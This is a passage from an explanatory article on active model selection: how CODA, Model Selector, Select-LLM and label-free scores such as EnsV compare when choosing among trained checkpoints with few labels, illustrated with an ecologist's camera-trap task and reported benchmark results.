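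She also shouldn't report the accuracy from step 4 as her chosen checkpoint's accuracy. The method picks photographs on which the candidates disagree, and these are probably harder than average. To estimate the checkpoint's accuracy, she would have to label a separate random sample.

### CODA and the errors of each checkpoint

Model Selector treats a mistake about a badger like any other mistake. CODA, the method in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, keeps a separate record for each species. It describes every checkpoint by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. If the badger row has 0.7 under "badger" and 0.3 under "fox", the checkpoint mistakes 30 per cent of badgers for foxes. CODA doesn't know these numbers, so it keeps a probability distribution over each row and updates it as labels come in:

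1. For each photograph, add up the probabilities from all the checkpoints and take the top class as a provisional label.
2. Compare each checkpoint with the provisional labels to get a first estimate of its matrix. Blend this with a cautious default, in which the checkpoint is right about half of the animals in each class.
3. Use the matrices and the estimated share of each class to calculate the probability that each checkpoint is the most accurate.
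4. For each unlabelled photograph, calculate how much its label should reduce the uncertainty about which checkpoint is best. Ask a person to label the one with the largest expected reduction.
5. Update the row for the true class in every checkpoint's matrix, giving the new label a small weight. Return to step 3.

Labelling one badger image therefore changes the estimate of how well each checkpoint classifies all the other badgers. CODA also uses the provisional labels to make initial estimates of how good each checkpoint is, whereas Model Selector starts by rating them all equally.

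The CODA paper tested the method on 26 tasks with over 3,500 models. On more than half of the tasks, CODA found a model within 1 point of the best with fewer than 25 labels, and on more than 80 per cent it needed fewer than 100. When the oracle gaps after each of the first 100 labels were added up, CODA had the lowest total of the six methods compared on 18 tasks.

CODA did badly on CivilComments, where models detect toxic comments, and on CoLA, where they classify sentences as grammatical or not. On CoLA, its choice was 0.4 points below the best model after 50 labels and 56 points below it after 100, because the extra labels made it switch to a model that gives every sentence the same answer. Both datasets have unequal classes, and CODA overestimated how common the rarer class was. The nuclear norm score has a similar weakness. CODA may still work for camera traps, since it did well on iWildCam,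 whose classes are also very unequal.

### The same tasks with and without labels

No study seems to have been designed to find how many labels it takes to beat a label-free score. But the supplement to the CODA paper gives oracle gaps on the same tasks for methods that use a few labels and methods that use none, in separate tables. The averages below come from those tables and are in percentage points. The first group contains checkpoints adapted between photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. The second has four tasks from the WILDS benchmark, including iWildCam and the tumour slides of Camelyon17. The third has ten image and text tasks, mostly with models from public collections. EnsV is the label-free method that picks the checkpoint whose predictions are closest to the average prediction.

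| Method | Labels | Adapted (12 tasks) | WILDS (4) | Public models (10) | All 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 4.4 | | | |
| Nuclear norm | 0 | 4.9 | | | |
| EnsV | 0 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| CODA, before any labels | 0 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Random photographs | 50 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Model Selector | 50 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| CODA | 50 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
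| Random photographs | 100 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Model Selector | 100 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CODA | 100 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

CoLA alone accounts for CODA's poor average after 100 labels. Without it, the average over the other 25 tasks is 0.5 points.

Labels helped least with the adapted checkpoints, where 50 random labels did no better than EnsV did with none, and CODA's first 50 labels didn't reduce its average gap. On the other 14 tasks, the label-free methods lost around 4 points, and 50 labels removed much of that loss even when chosen at random.

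Results vary widely around these averages. On iWildCam, the task most like the ecologist's, EnsV chose a checkpoint 0.9 points below the best. With 100 labels, CODA came no closer, and random labelling was 1.4 points below. On Camelyon17, EnsV's choice was 13.1 points below the best, and 50 random labels cut the gap to 0.5. Garg and colleagues' proof implies that a user can't tell from unlabelled images alone which of these situations she is in. So the strongest argument for labelling a small sample is that it protects the ecologist from a very bad choice, even if it often only confirms the one she would have made anyway.

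The supplement says the nuclear norm method picks the model with the *smallest* nuclear norm, when it should pick the largest. This may be only an error in the description, because the gaps in the nuclear norm row are identical to those for entropy on seven of the 12 tasks, which would be unlikely if one of the two scores were reversed.

### Labels for language models

With language models, active selection has to measure how similar the answers are instead of checking whether they match. Select-LLM, the method in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026), starts by giving every model the same probability of being the best, as Model Selector does. It then picks the question on which the models most likely to be best give the least similar answers. A person supplies a reference answer, and Select-LLM raises the probability of the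 models whose answers resemble it.

Select-LLM needed 15 to 82 per cent fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best model on all 23 datasets, which covered 156 models. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to questions that arrive in a stream and reports label savings of up to 72 per cent.

Both methods need a reliable reference answer for each chosen question. These answers are easy to provide if the ecologist wants a model to name the animal in a field note. If she wants summaries, she would have to write one for each label, and the benefit would depend on how the method measures similarity. On one set of news summaries, Select-LLM reduced the number of labels needed to find a near-best model by 85 per cent with a measure based on shared wording and by 50 per cent with one based on meaning.

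### When labels are expensive or impossible

The ecologist can label her own photographs, but other users may need a specialist. If a pathologist takes ten minutes per tissue slide, 300 labels take 50 hours, so active selection saves much more time. But the examples it selects, where the models disagree, are often dark, blurred or ambiguous, so people probably mislabel them more often than a random sample. Model Selector and CODA treat every label as correct. A second opinion on each chosen slide would help, though it would take some of the time saved.

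Label-free scores are most useful when no one can provide labels in time, or when the task needs too many of them. The label may be a patient's health in five years, or privacy rules may prevent anyone from looking at the images. Even a few labels per choice can add up when the choice is repeated. Choosing a model separately for each of 200 forests, with 50 labels per forest, would take 10,000 labels.

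Active selection, like confidence scores and voting, chooses models for their direct accuracy, so it can't help the ecologist sort animals by age. She could instead label a random sample and run the nearest-neighbour or logistic baseline on each checkpoint's features. But she would also need labels for fine-tuning, and she couldn't train on any she held back to choose a checkpoint.

*AgentSSL* measured this trade-off, although its candidates were complete training programs instead of saved checkpoints. It compared two ways to use a fixed number of labels. One used them all for training and chose a program with a label-free score. The other used half for training and half for choosing, and was tested with five methods of picking examples to label. Splitting the labels raised accuracy by 19 to 26 points on photographs of diseased retinas and by up to 15 points on driving scenes. On the other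 four datasets it lowered accuracy by 1 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and the method. Using labels to choose a program helped where the label-free score had failed, but a user would need some labels to know that the score had failed.
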